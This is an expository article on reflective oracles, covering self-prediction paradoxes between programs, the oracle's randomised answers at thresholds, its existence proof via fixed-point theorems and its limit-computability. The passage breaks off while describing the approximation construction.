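# Reflective oracles: how formal agents can predict themselves and each other

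## Why can perfect reasoners not simply compute each other's choices?

A reflective oracle is an idealised mathematical device that tells a computer program how likely another program is to give a given output, even when both programs consult the same device. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposed it as a foundation for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Theorists use it to study reasoning without limits on computing time, and later work has applied it to prediction and to players who learn about one another. This work all starts from the problem of agents trying to predict each other's choices.

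Decision theory usually assumes a perfect reasoner, which may be unsure which of several possible worlds it is in but can deduce exactly what each of its actions would bring about in any one of them. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of how desirable each possible outcome is, weighted by the outcome's probability. Fallenstein and colleagues grant that no real agent reasons like this, though much of statistics, economics and computer science relies on the idealisation. They object that the assumption causes problems even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, once the world contains a second reasoner of the same kind.

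### Matching Pennies between two programs

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The Matcher wins a dollar if the choices agree, and the Mismatcher wins if they differ.

Now suppose the two players are Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Every ordinary program has an equivalent Turing machine, and Turing machines, like ordinary programs, may run for ever without giving an answer. The two players are deterministic, so the same input always leads to the same output. Each starts deliberating with a complete description of the world at that moment, including the other machine's source code.

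Two programs can each have access to the other's full source code, even though it may seem that each would have to be longer than the other. The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem implies that one can write a program that obtains its own source code and computes with it. The usual method, called quining, is to store a template with a gap in it and have the program fill the gap with a copy of the template. The same method works for two programs that need each other's code.

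Suppose that each machine plays whatever wins against its prediction of the other, and that both predictions are correct. The Matcher is deterministic, so its choice is fixed as either heads or tails. If it plays heads, the Mismatcher predicts this and plays tails. But then the Matcher predicts tails and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that it plays tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. At least one of the machines must therefore fail to predict the other, even though it has the other's complete design and as much time as it needs.

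The natural way for a machine to predict its opponent's choice is to run the opponent's code and look at the result. This works against a program that always plays heads. But if both players use this method, the Matcher runs the Mismatcher, which runs the Matcher, and so on, and neither ever chooses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this regress to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley will think that Vizzini thinks. The contest has the same structure as Matching Pennies.

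A program could stop the simulation after a fixed number of steps and guess. It would then always finish, but an opponent can exploit this. For any Matcher that always finishes with a choice, Kleene's theorem lets one write a Mismatcher that obtains its own source code, runs the Matcher on that code until the Matcher finishes, and plays the other side of the coin. The Matcher loses to this opponent but would have won with the opposite choice. So no program that always reaches a decision can give the best reply to every opponent.

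This is an instance of diagonalisation, the argument that rules out a perfect predictor by constructing a program that looks up the prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite. In much of computability theory such a program is constructed only for the proof, but in Matching Pennies it is an ordinary player trying to win.

The rules could assign a default move to any program that never finishes, and in some games that is enough. If two players only want to meet at one of two places, a program that simulates its opponent and copies the move will always give a best reply, provided that both defaults are the same place. If the simulations never end, both players go to that place and still meet. Defaults don't solve the problem in Matching Pennies, because any pair of definite moves, including defaults, leaves a loser who would have won by switching.

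Programs can also use each other's code without simulating it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Simulation leads to an infinite regress there too, so the regress does not depend on opposed interests. The paper instead proposes a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. They settle on a definite outcome, mutual cooperation, but Matching Pennies has no definite outcome on which two good predictors could settle. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Barasz and colleagues met several obstacles when they looked for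 a criterion for the best program. They note a similarity to impossibility results by Anderlini and Canning for Turing machines that can read each other's code.

### Binmore's statement of the problem

The economist Ken Binmore described the difficulty in general terms almost thirty years before reflective oracles, in *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1987). He remarked that one could then easily name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium for games in which a move may reveal information, with a serious case for each. He considered players that are Turing machines and supposed that they exchange their Gödel numbers before play. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a complete program, so the players in effect swap source code.

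Fallenstein and colleagues quote Binmore's argument that perfect rationality is, in one sense, an unattainable ideal. He reasons that a perfectly rational machine ought to predict the opposing machines perfectly, since it knows every detail of their design. He grants that a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as input, can do this, but argues that no machine can both predict its opponents perfectly and make its own move in the same game.

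The argument depends on the fact that a player's forecast, unlike an observer's, affects the game. It determines the player's move, which the opponent is trying to forecast. Binmore somewhat overstates what an observer can predict, since running a program reveals its output only if the program eventually stops, and two players that simulate each other never do. His point about players still holds, at least for deterministic machines.

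Binmore thought that a player could not escape the circle by assuming that its opponents reason just as it does. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he compares such a player to a bridge expert who usually loses, and who explains that he played correctly and would have won if his opponents had too. For Binmore, rational behaviour includes being able to exploit bad play. A player must therefore be able to consider opponents who reason differently, and a theory that covers only copies of oneself does not address most of the problem.

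### Why a halting oracle does not help

Simulation fails by running for ever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no Turing machine can detect in advance, for all programs, which ones will do so. Theorists can still study what would follow if a machine had the answers. They equip it with an oracle, a device that answers yes-or-no questions in one step, whether or not any program could compute the answers. A halting oracle answers the question of whether a given ordinary Turing machine ever stops.

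A player with a halting oracle can predict every ordinary program. It first asks the oracle whether the program stops. If the answer is yes, the player runs the program and reads off the result; if no, it knows that no result will come. But the opponent in our game is supposed to be an equally good reasoner, so it has a halting oracle too, and the oracle only covers programs that don't consult one. The player could still simulate its opponent step by step, using its own oracle to answer the opponent's questions, but if the opponent does the same, they simulate each other forever, as before.

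Using the halting oracle more cleverly would not close the gap, because diagonalisation also applies to machines that have the oracle. Suppose that one such machine could predict all the others. Then another could obtain the prediction about itself and do the opposite. Only a stronger oracle can decide whether machines with a halting oracle halt, and it cannot decide the same question for machines that consult it. Logicians call each step to a stronger oracle a Turing jump, and the steps go on without end. A player with a stronger oracle can predict opponents from the level below, but players at the same level still face the regress.

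The same problem arises in the theory of prediction, where the goal is to find a single predictor that does nearly as well as every hypothesis in some large class. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that if the class is built on any deterministic oracle, a machine with that oracle cannot compute the best predictor's forecasts. A machine with the oracle's Turing jump can compute them, but moving to the jump also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and the new machine cannot compute the forecasts of the best predictor for the larger class.

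### How classical game theory avoids the difficulty

Game theorists have long handled Matching Pennies without simulation by letting players use mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, such as heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3. An opponent can know the whole distribution and still not know which side the player will show.

The theory then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others, so that no player can raise its expected utility by changing its own strategy alone. Matching Pennies has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose heads with probability 0.5. If the Mismatcher favoured heads even slightly, the Matcher would do best to play heads every time, and the Mismatcher would then do better to play tails. In equilibrium, each player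 can predict the other's strategy correctly but gains nothing from doing so.

This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain how players reason their way to their strategies. Equilibrium is a condition on a set of strategies, and its definition gives a player no procedure for finding its own strategy. Wyeth and colleagues object that it is unclear why players should learn to play any particular equilibrium, which is a serious problem in games with several.

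Fallenstein and colleagues set out to remove a second drawback. The classical description of a game requires an explicit list of all the players, with their actions and payoffs. It treats players as special objects whose strategies come from outside, while everything else in the game follows fixed rules. But real players are physical things, no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds.

A reasoner might model its surroundings as one large computation, such as a set of physical laws applied to a starting state. Other agents are part of that computation, and nothing marks them as agents. To use classical game theory, the reasoner would first have to decide which processes count as players, and it is not obvious whether a thermostat or an automatic trading program should. It would then have to look for an equilibrium among the players, but predict everything else directly. Decision theory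 was meant to provide a single rule for the whole world, which is to work out what each action leads to and take the best one. If players need separate treatment, that rule no longer covers the parts of the world that contain other reasoners.

Letting the programs flip coins does not solve the problem. A probabilistic machine is a Turing machine that can flip coins, so its output has a probability distribution. Two such machines could play the equilibrium of Matching Pennies by each flipping a fair coin. But if each tried to find its best reply by predicting the other, it would need the probabilities of the other's moves, and simulating the other to find them leads to the same regress as before.

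Fallenstein and colleagues keep the players as ordinary programs within the world but change the oracle they consult. Their oracle answers questions about how likely a machine is to give a certain output, even when that machine consults the same oracle. It avoids diagonalisation by answering some of these questions at random. Agents that use it to choose can treat their opponents as an ordinary part of the environment. When such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, and the randomness of their mixed strategies comes from the oracle's answers.

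## What does a reflective oracle answer, and how does it avoid paradox?

A query to a reflective oracle consists of a probabilistic machine M and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1. The question is whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and the oracle returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. M may submit queries about itself.

In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) consider a simpler oracle that returns M's output bit instead of answering questions about its probability. If M runs for ever, the oracle may return either bit. Diagonalisation defeats this oracle too. A program that asks the oracle for its own output and returns the opposite bit always stops, so the exception for programs that run for ever doesn't apply. No oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question can be right about this program.

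### The two conditions

Suppose for now that M stops with probability 1 and always outputs either 0 or 1. Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Reflective Oracles*, call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions for every such machine and every threshold:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

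If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may always answer 1, always answer 0, or choose at random with any odds. So an answer of 1 means the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 means it is at most p. Both statements are true when the probability equals p, so the oracle never gives a false answer by randomising there.

The conditions look circular, because the probability that M outputs 1 may depend on the oracle's answers. But we can treat the oracle as a fixed, infinite table rather than a device that computes its answers. For each query, the table gives the probability that the oracle answers 1. Given the whole table, every machine has a definite output distribution, because its only sources of randomness are its own coin flips and the oracle's answers. The oracle is reflective if every entry in the table meets the conditions when checked against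 these distributions. It is not obvious that such a table exists, and the next section explains the proof that at least one does.

Fallenstein and colleagues also use a weaker notion. An oracle is reflective on a set of queries if it meets the conditions for those queries, however it answers the others. This is often enough, because a single game may involve only a few queries.

A table with one number per query describes the oracle completely only because separate calls are assumed to be independent, even when they repeat the same query. When the oracle randomises, a machine that submits a query twice may get two different answers, and two machines that submit the same query get separate random draws. An answer therefore gives information about the distribution of M's output but does not reveal the result of a particular run.

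A machine that needs consistent answers has to store them. Kusum uses this technique in a proof about a program that works from approximate values and may request the same value several times. The machine that supplies the values stores each one and returns the stored copy for repeat requests.

### Machines that consult the oracle about themselves

O(M, p) denotes the oracle's answer to the query about M and p. The standard test case is the liar, the machine M = 1 − O(M, 1/2). It obtains its own source code by quining, queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer.

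Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. The liar outputs 1 when the answer is 0, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were less than 1/2, the liar would output 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle would then have to answer 1, making x equal to 1. If x were greater than 1/2, the liar would output 1 with probability below 1/2, and x would have to be 0. So x must be 1/2. The liar then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, which is the threshold at which the oracle may randomise. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer this query with even odds.

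The liar still does the opposite of every answer it receives, but those answers are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its outputs are too. Other machines can predict the liar as well as they could predict a fair coin. If a machine asks whether the liar outputs 1 with probability above 0.4, the oracle always answers 1, and if the threshold is 0.6, it always answers 0.

The odds depend on the liar's threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the liar is M = 1 − O(M, 0.3). If the oracle answered 1 with probability 0.6, the liar would output 1 with probability 0.4, which is above the threshold, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. If the oracle answered 1 with probability 0.8, the liar would output 1 with probability 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the oracle would have to answer 0 every time. The oracle is consistent only if it answers 1 with probability 0.7, so that the liar outputs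 1 with probability 0.3. In general, a liar with threshold p outputs 1 with probability p, and the oracle answers 1 to its query with probability 1 − p.

A variant of the liar shows why the independence of calls matters. Suppose M submits the query (M, 1/2) twice and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. Since the calls are independent, both answers are 1 with probability x², and M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². By the same reasoning as before, this probability must be 1/2, so x is the square root of 1/2, or about 0.707. If a repeated query always got the same answer, the second call would add nothing and x would be 1/2. An oracle may therefore have to randomise with an irrational probability even though the machine's program contains only rational numbers.

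The truth-teller is the machine M = O(M, 1/2), which outputs whatever the oracle answers about it. The oracle can always answer 1 or always answer 0, and either answer is right because the truth-teller outputs the same value. The oracle may also answer 1 with probability 1/2, because the truth-teller then outputs 1 with a probability equal to the threshold. No other probability is consistent. If the oracle answered 1 with probability 0.8, for instance, the truth-teller would output 1 with probability 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time.

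The conditions fix the answer to the liar's query but allow the answer to the truth-teller's query to be 0, 0.5 or 1. Each reflective oracle has one of these values in its table, and different oracles may have different values. A later section considers what follows when several answers are consistent.

### Finding another machine's distribution

A single answer places the probability that M outputs 1 on one side of a threshold. A machine can find this probability, which we can call q, as accurately as it likes by binary search. It first submits the threshold 1/2. If the answer is 1, then q lies between 1/2 and 1, and if the answer is 0, then q lies between 0 and 1/2. The machine next submits the midpoint of the remaining range, and continues in the same way. Suppose that M simply flips a biased coin and outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The first five queries then go as follows:

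| Threshold | Answer | Remaining range for q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

Each query halves the range, so ten queries narrow it to less than 0.001. As Wyeth and colleagues note, the search uses only M's description and never runs M. This avoids the infinite regress of two players simulating each other. Two machines can each do a ten-query search on the other, and both searches finish, even if each machine's output depends on what it finds.

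The search still closes in on q when the oracle gives a random answer. For the liar, q is 0.5, so the first query falls exactly on q and gets a random answer. If the answer is 1, the range becomes 0.5 to 1, and every later answer is 0, which brings the upper end down towards 0.5. If the answer is 0, the range becomes 0 to 0.5, and every later answer is 1, which brings the lower end up towards 0.5.

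However, no matter how many queries the search makes, the range still includes values close to 0.5 but different from it. Repeating the query at 0.5 sometimes settles whether q is exactly 0.5. If the searcher receives both answers, q must be at least 0.5 and at most 0.5. But the oracle need not randomise when the probability equals the threshold. For a machine that flips a fair coin, the oracle may answer 1 every time, and the searcher cannot then tell whether q is 0.5 or slightly more.

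Diagonalisation shows that no program can correctly report, for every machine, whether the machine's probability q of outputting 1 is at least 1/2. If such a program existed, a machine could run it on the machine's own code and output 0 if the report is yes and 1 if it is no, making the report wrong either way. An oracle that returned the exact value of q would fail for the same reason. Wyeth and colleagues explain that randomisation at the threshold prevents a machine from determining q exactly.

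Although a machine cannot always learn q exactly, it can output 1 with probability exactly q. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor give a procedure that combines the binary search with coin flips. In each round, the machine flips a fair coin and submits the current threshold to the oracle. On heads, the machine outputs the oracle's answer and stops. On tails, it uses the answer to choose the next threshold and starts another round. The procedure stops with probability 1, after two rounds on average.

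In the example of the biased coin, the oracle's answers in successive rounds are the binary digits of 0.3, starting with 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The machine therefore outputs 1 if it stops in the second, fifth or sixth round, which have probabilities 1/4, 1/32 and 1/64. These add up to about 0.297, and later rounds supply the rest of the 0.3.

### Machines that may never stop

The two conditions cover only machines that stop with probability 1, and no program can determine in general which machines these are. This matters for a predictor that considers every program as a hypothesis, since some programs run forever. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore give a stronger definition. The oracle must still answer 1 with certainty if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, but it must answer 0 with certainty if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. For machines that always stop with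 a 0 or a 1, the two definitions are equivalent because the probabilities of the two outputs add up to 1.

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.3. The oracle must answer 1 at every threshold below 0.2 and 0 at every threshold above 0.5. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the stronger conditions don't constrain its answer. One way to give the machine a full distribution is to divide the missing 0.3 between the two outputs.

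Wyeth and colleagues build such a decision into their definition by requiring a single cut-off q for each machine and input. It must lie between the probability of outputting 1 and one minus the probability of outputting 0, so between 0.2 and 0.5 in the example. The oracle answers 1 at thresholds below q and 0 at thresholds above q, and may randomise only at q. If M stops with probability 1 and always outputs 0 or 1, both bounds equal the probability of outputting 1, so q is the same number as before.

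Suppose that q is 0.4 in the example. The oracle then answers as it would for a machine that always stops and outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. It has assigned 0.2 of the missing 0.3 to output 1 and 0.1 to output 0. The resulting distribution is called the machine's completion, and another machine can find it by binary search, as before. The coin-flipping procedure still works too. It turns a machine that may run forever into one that stops with probability 1 and gives each output at least as often as the original.

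For a machine that never stops, q can be any number from 0 to 1. The oracle sets this value, rather than the machine's behaviour, so the same oracle may assign different values of q to two programs with the same output probabilities.

A machine cannot refute the oracle by running forever. For example, one variant of the liar outputs 1 if the oracle answers 0 to (M, 1/2), and runs forever if the oracle answers 1. The oracle can answer 1 every time. The machine then never halts, so it never outputs 0, and the answer breaks no condition.

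A drawback of completion is that the oracle's answers do not necessarily show whether a machine stops. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) explains why no oracle of this kind could always show this. If one could, a machine could ask the oracle whether the machine itself will run forever, then run forever exactly when the answer is no, so either answer would be wrong.

Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can tell, for every program and with every reflective oracle, whether the program stops, even if it only has to be right more than half the time. For example, suppose a machine runs an ordinary program and outputs 1 if the program stops. If the program stops, the oracle must answer 1 at the threshold 1/2. But if the program runs forever, the machine has no output and the oracle may also answer 1, so an answer of 1 doesn't show that the program stops.

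### Longer outputs and larger alphabets

A theory of prediction or of repeated games needs machines that produce more than one bit. *Multibit reflective oracles* deals with machines that write an endless stream of bits. A query then consists of a machine, a string of bits and a threshold p, and the question is whether the machine's output begins with that string with probability greater than p. If a machine stops writing, the oracle answers as though the machine continued, with an arbitrary but fixed distribution over the remaining bits.

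*Single bit reflective oracles are enough* (Fallenstein, 2015) describes a simpler method, which later papers adopted. The machine takes all the bits so far as its input and outputs only the next one. A query then contains a machine, an input and a threshold, and the answers are about the probability of the next bit given the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a longer string. For example, if the first bit is 1 with probability 0.6, the second is then 0 with probability 0.5, and the third is then 1 with probability 0.9, the string 101 has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27.

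Wyeth and colleagues extend the definition to machines with more than two possible outputs. Each query is whether the machine produces a particular output with probability greater than p. If the machine may run for ever, the cut-offs for its outputs must be chosen together so that they form a probability distribution. For example, a machine might output *a* with probability 0.3, *b* with probability 0.2 and *c* with probability 0.1, and run for ever with probability 0.4. If each cut-off were chosen separately, each could include all of the remaining 0.4, so the cut-off for *a* could be as high as 0.7, for *b* 0.6 and for *c* 0.5, which add up to 1.8 instead of 1.

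This problem does not arise with two outputs, because the completed probability of 0 is 1 minus the completed probability of 1. For larger alphabets, Wyeth and colleagues require the cut-offs to add up to 1 and each to be at least as large as the machine's actual probability of giving that output. In the example, cut-offs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would satisfy both conditions.

In a game, some machines choose actions while others produce what the players observe, and the players may have different actions available. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle for all these kinds of output, because separate oracles would each have to answer questions about machines that consult the others. They divide the symbols into types, and the cut-offs add up to 1 within each type. The symbol in the query indicates which type of output to expect. If a machine that should choose an action outputs something else, the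 oracle treats the machine as if it ran for ever and divides the probability among the actions.

### The looser definition of 2016

Leike and colleagues use only the stronger pair of conditions, without a cut-off, and consider machines with two outputs. Their oracle may randomise at every threshold between the probability of outputting 1 and one minus the probability of outputting 0, with different odds at each. For the machine that runs for ever with probability 0.3, it could answer 1 with probability 0.1 at the threshold 0.3 and with probability 0.9 at the threshold 0.4. This is odd, because any probability above 0.4 is also above 0.3, but the conditions permit it.

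A binary search may then arrive at different values on different runs. Leike and colleagues therefore define the completed probability of 1 as the average of the values the search approaches. Suppose a machine never stops and the oracle answers every query about it with a fair coin flip. The search is then equally likely to end anywhere between 0 and 1, so the completed probability is 1/2.

Wyeth and colleagues reserve the term "reflective oracle" for oracles with a single cut-off step, and attribute this stricter definition to Fallenstein and colleagues. But the 2015 paper states the same conditions as Leike and colleagues, although the oracle constructed in its proof does have a single cut-off. Wyeth and colleagues note that the looser definition slightly simplifies the proof that a computer can approximate a reflective oracle, but is hard to extend beyond two outputs. Kusum also uses the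 stricter definition.

The two definitions differ only for machines that may fail to output a 0 or a 1. If a machine always outputs one of these, the interval in which the oracle may randomise is a single point. The liar and the truth-teller each call the oracle once and then stop, so the oracle's possible answers about them are the same under both definitions.

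## Does such an oracle exist, and can it be computed?

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one table of answer probabilities meets the two conditions for a reflective oracle, though their proof gives no method for finding it. No program can compute the answer probabilities of any reflective oracle. But a program can approximate some reflective oracles, with guesses that converge to the right values.

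### The existence proof

The proof defines how to update candidates that may be inconsistent, and shows that the update can leave some candidate unchanged. Each candidate consists of an answer table and an output table. The answer table lists, for each query (M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1. The output table lists, for each machine M, the probability that M outputs 1. In most candidates the two tables are inconsistent. For example, the output table may list 0.9 for a machine while the answer table has the oracle answer 0 for that machine at the threshold 1/2.

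An update replaces both tables. The new answer for (M, p) must be 1 if M's entry in the old output table is greater than p, and 0 if that entry is less than p. If the entry equals p, the new answer can be any number from 0 to 1.

The new output table looks one step ahead. Fallenstein and colleagues treat a machine in the middle of a computation as a machine in its own right, so a single step turns one machine into another. M's new entry depends on what M does first:

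- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, its new entry is N's old entry.
- If M flips a coin and becomes one of two machines, its new entry is the average of their old entries, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- If M consults the oracle, the same rule applies, with weights from the old answer table.
- If M stops, its new entry is its output, 0 or 1. If it has stopped with any other output, any entry is allowed.

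A fixed point is a candidate that is one of its own allowed updates. The liar outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about it, and for this machine we can skip the intermediate steps and track only two numbers. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 at the threshold 1/2, and let y be the liar's entry in the output table. The new y is 1 − x, and the new x is 1 if y is above 1/2 and 0 if y is below 1/2.

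If we start at (0, 0) and keep updating, the pair (x, y) goes to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), so it never settles. But (1/2, 1/2) is a fixed point. Since y equals the threshold, the new x may be any number, including 1/2, and the new y is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's 1952 theorem to show that a fixed point exists for all machines at once. The theorem extends Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, which the proof needs because the tables have infinitely many entries. It guarantees a fixed point if the space of candidates and the allowed updates meet the following requirements.

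The space of candidates must be convex and compact. It is convex because every entry lies between 0 and 1, so any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. Compactness here means that every infinite sequence of candidates has a subsequence in which each entry converges. This holds because the entries are bounded and can be arranged in a single list. Wyeth and colleagues give the topological details and show that reasoning about sequences is enough.

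Each candidate must have at least one allowed update. This condition holds because the rules allow at least one value for every entry, and a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1.

The set of allowed updates must also be convex and closed. Once we fix the old candidate, each new entry either has one permitted value or may be anything from 0 to 1, so any weighted average of allowed updates is also allowed, as is the limit of any convergent sequence of them. The rule for oracle calls multiplies answer probabilities by output probabilities, but both come from the old candidate, so the result is a single number.

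Finally, the correspondence between candidates and their updates must have a closed graph. This means that if a sequence of candidates converges, and we choose an allowed update for each so that the updates converge too, then the limit of the updates is an allowed update of the limit candidate. For the output table, this follows from taking limits on both sides of each rule. For the answer table, if M's output entry converges to a number greater than p, then from some point on the entries are greater than p, so the new answers are all 1, and so is their limit. The same reasoning works if the limit of the entries is less than p, and if it equals p, every answer is allowed.

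The last two requirements explain why the oracle has to randomise at the threshold. If M's output entries approach p from above, the new answers are all 1, so a closed graph requires that 1 be allowed at p. If they approach from below, 0 must be allowed too. The set containing only 0 and 1 is not convex, so every probability in between must also be allowed. Without randomisation, the liar has no fixed point, because x is always 0 or 1, so y = 1 − x never equals the threshold.

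The rules only make the fixed point's output table consistent from one step to the next, so we must still check that the table describes what machines really do. Fallenstein and colleagues show by induction that, for any number of steps, M's entry is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within that many steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within that many steps. If M stops with probability 1 and always outputs 0 or 1, both bounds converge to the probability that M outputs 1, so the entry equals that probability. If M may run for ever, the entry may lie anywhere between the limits of the two bounds, and it serves as the cut-off q that completes M's distribution.

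Wyeth and colleagues adapt the proof to machines with more than two possible outputs. Their output table lists a probability distribution for each machine. A weighted average of two distributions is another distribution, so the updates stay within the permitted space and the cut-offs always add up to 1.

By the second part of the theorem, we can fix the answers to some queries in advance, in any way, and still find an oracle that is reflective on all the others. The proof holds the fixed answers constant during updates. These answers may be wrong, but Wyeth and colleagues describe a case in which the whole oracle is reflective. Suppose a group of machines consult the oracle only about one another, and the fixed answers about them already meet the conditions. The answers to all other queries don't affect these machines, so the fixed answers remain right.

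The existence proof relies heavily on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, and Leike and colleagues call it non-constructive. Sam Eisenstat's *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) derives Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a special case of Kakutani's, from the existence of reflective oracles. Eisenstat points out that this is circular as a proof of Brouwer's theorem, since the existence of the oracles is proved using Kakutani's.

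### Building an oracle from a game

For a finite set of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof that also provides a way to find the answers. The set must be closed, meaning that machines in it only submit queries from the set. There must also be a number B such that no machine in the set consults the oracle more than B times. The liar's single query meets both requirements with B = 1.

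The construction turns a set of n queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each of which chooses 0 or 1. Each query has one main player, whose probability of choosing 1 in equilibrium is the probability that the oracle answers 1. Each query also has B copy players, which represent the separate calls that a machine may make. They choose 1 with the same probability as the main player but independently of it. Each copy player has an auxiliary player, which serves only to keep the copy's probability equal to the main player's.

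Because a machine makes at most B calls, we can list every combination of answers and write its probability of outputting 1 as a polynomial in the answer probabilities. The main player for the query (M, p) receives p if it plays 0. If it plays 1, the amount it receives depends on the copies and on average equals the probability that M outputs 1. It therefore plays 1 if that probability is above p, plays 0 if it is below p, and may mix if the two are equal. These are the conditions for a reflective oracle.

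The game for the liar has three players:

| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Main | For playing 0, it gets 1/2. For playing 1, it gets 1 if the copy plays 0, and otherwise 0. |
| Copy | 1 if it matches the auxiliary player, otherwise 0 |
| Auxiliary | 1 if it matches the main player and the copy does not, otherwise 0 |

Let x be the probability that the main player plays 1, and c the probability that the copy does. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is c(1 − x) if it plays 0 and x(1 − c) if it plays 1. The first payoff exceeds the second by c − x. If c were greater than x, the auxiliary player would always play 0. The copy would then always play 0 to match it, making c equal to 0, which cannot be greater than x. If c were less than x, the auxiliary player and the copy would both always play 1, making c equal to 1, which cannot be less than x. So in equilibrium c equals x.

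The main player therefore expects 1 − x from playing 1 and 1/2 from playing 0. If x were less than 1/2, it would do best to always play 1, and if x were greater than 1/2, to always play 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so x is 1/2. The auxiliary player must also choose evenly, since otherwise the copy would not be willing to mix. The oracle from this equilibrium answers the liar's query with even odds, as any reflective oracle must.

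The copy is necessary even though the liar makes only one call. If the main player's payoff depended on its own action, it would get 0 for playing 1 and 1/2 for playing 0, so it would always play 0. An oracle that always answers 0 is wrong about the liar. With a separate copy, the main player treats the copy's behaviour as fixed when it compares its two actions.

The liar that makes two independent calls needs two copies and two auxiliary players, so its game has five players. In equilibrium, x is again the square root of 1/2, although all the payoffs are rational.

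John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so an oracle that is reflective on the set always exists. Any algorithm for finding equilibria will find one. A full reflective oracle, however, has to answer infinitely many queries, including queries about machines with no limit on their number of oracle calls. Conversely, agents that choose by consulting a reflective oracle play an equilibrium, as the next section explains.

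### Why no program can compute the answers

Suppose some program F halts on every query and returns a number within 0.1 of the probability that a reflective oracle answers 1. We can then write a machine D that obtains its own source code by quining and runs F on the query (D, 1/2). If F's estimate is above 1/2, D outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1.

D uses no coin flips and never consults the oracle, so it outputs the same bit every time. If it outputs 1, the probability that it outputs 1 is above the threshold, and the oracle must answer 1 with certainty. F's estimate is then at least 0.9, so D outputs 0. If D outputs 0, the oracle must answer 0 with certainty, the estimate is at most 0.1, and D outputs 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so F cannot exist. The argument works for any error smaller than 1/2.

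D resembles the liar, but instead of a random answer from the oracle, it receives an estimate of the probability of that answer. Its output is therefore fixed, and the oracle cannot randomise.

A program that flips coins can't replace the oracle either. Suppose one always stopped and answered 1 with exactly the right probability. An ordinary program could then go through the possible sequences of coin flips, adding up the probabilities of those that lead to 1 and those that lead to 0. Once the two sums together exceeded 0.9, it could give the probability of answering 1 to within 0.1, which we have just ruled out.

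The game construction doesn't provide such a program either. Setting up the payoffs for the query (D, 1/2) requires knowing what D outputs. If F worked by constructing games, it would have to run D, which would run F on the same query, and neither would finish. Bounded versions avoid this by covering only machines that finish quickly enough, and *Resource limited reflective oracles* describes such oracles as explicitly computable.

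### Approximating an oracle in the limit

A function that no program can compute may still be limit-computable, which means that some program produces an endless sequence of guesses for each input, and the guesses converge to the right value. We may have no way to tell how close the current guess is. For example, to guess whether a given program halts, we can run it, guess "no" while it runs, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but while it is "no" we cannot be sure that it will stay that way.

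Leike and colleagues prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Their program lists all queries and builds larger and more precise tables. At level k, a table covers the first k queries and assigns each a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. At level 1, three tables are possible, because the entry for the first query can be 0, 1/2 or 1. At level 10, a table has ten entries, each a multiple of 1/1024.

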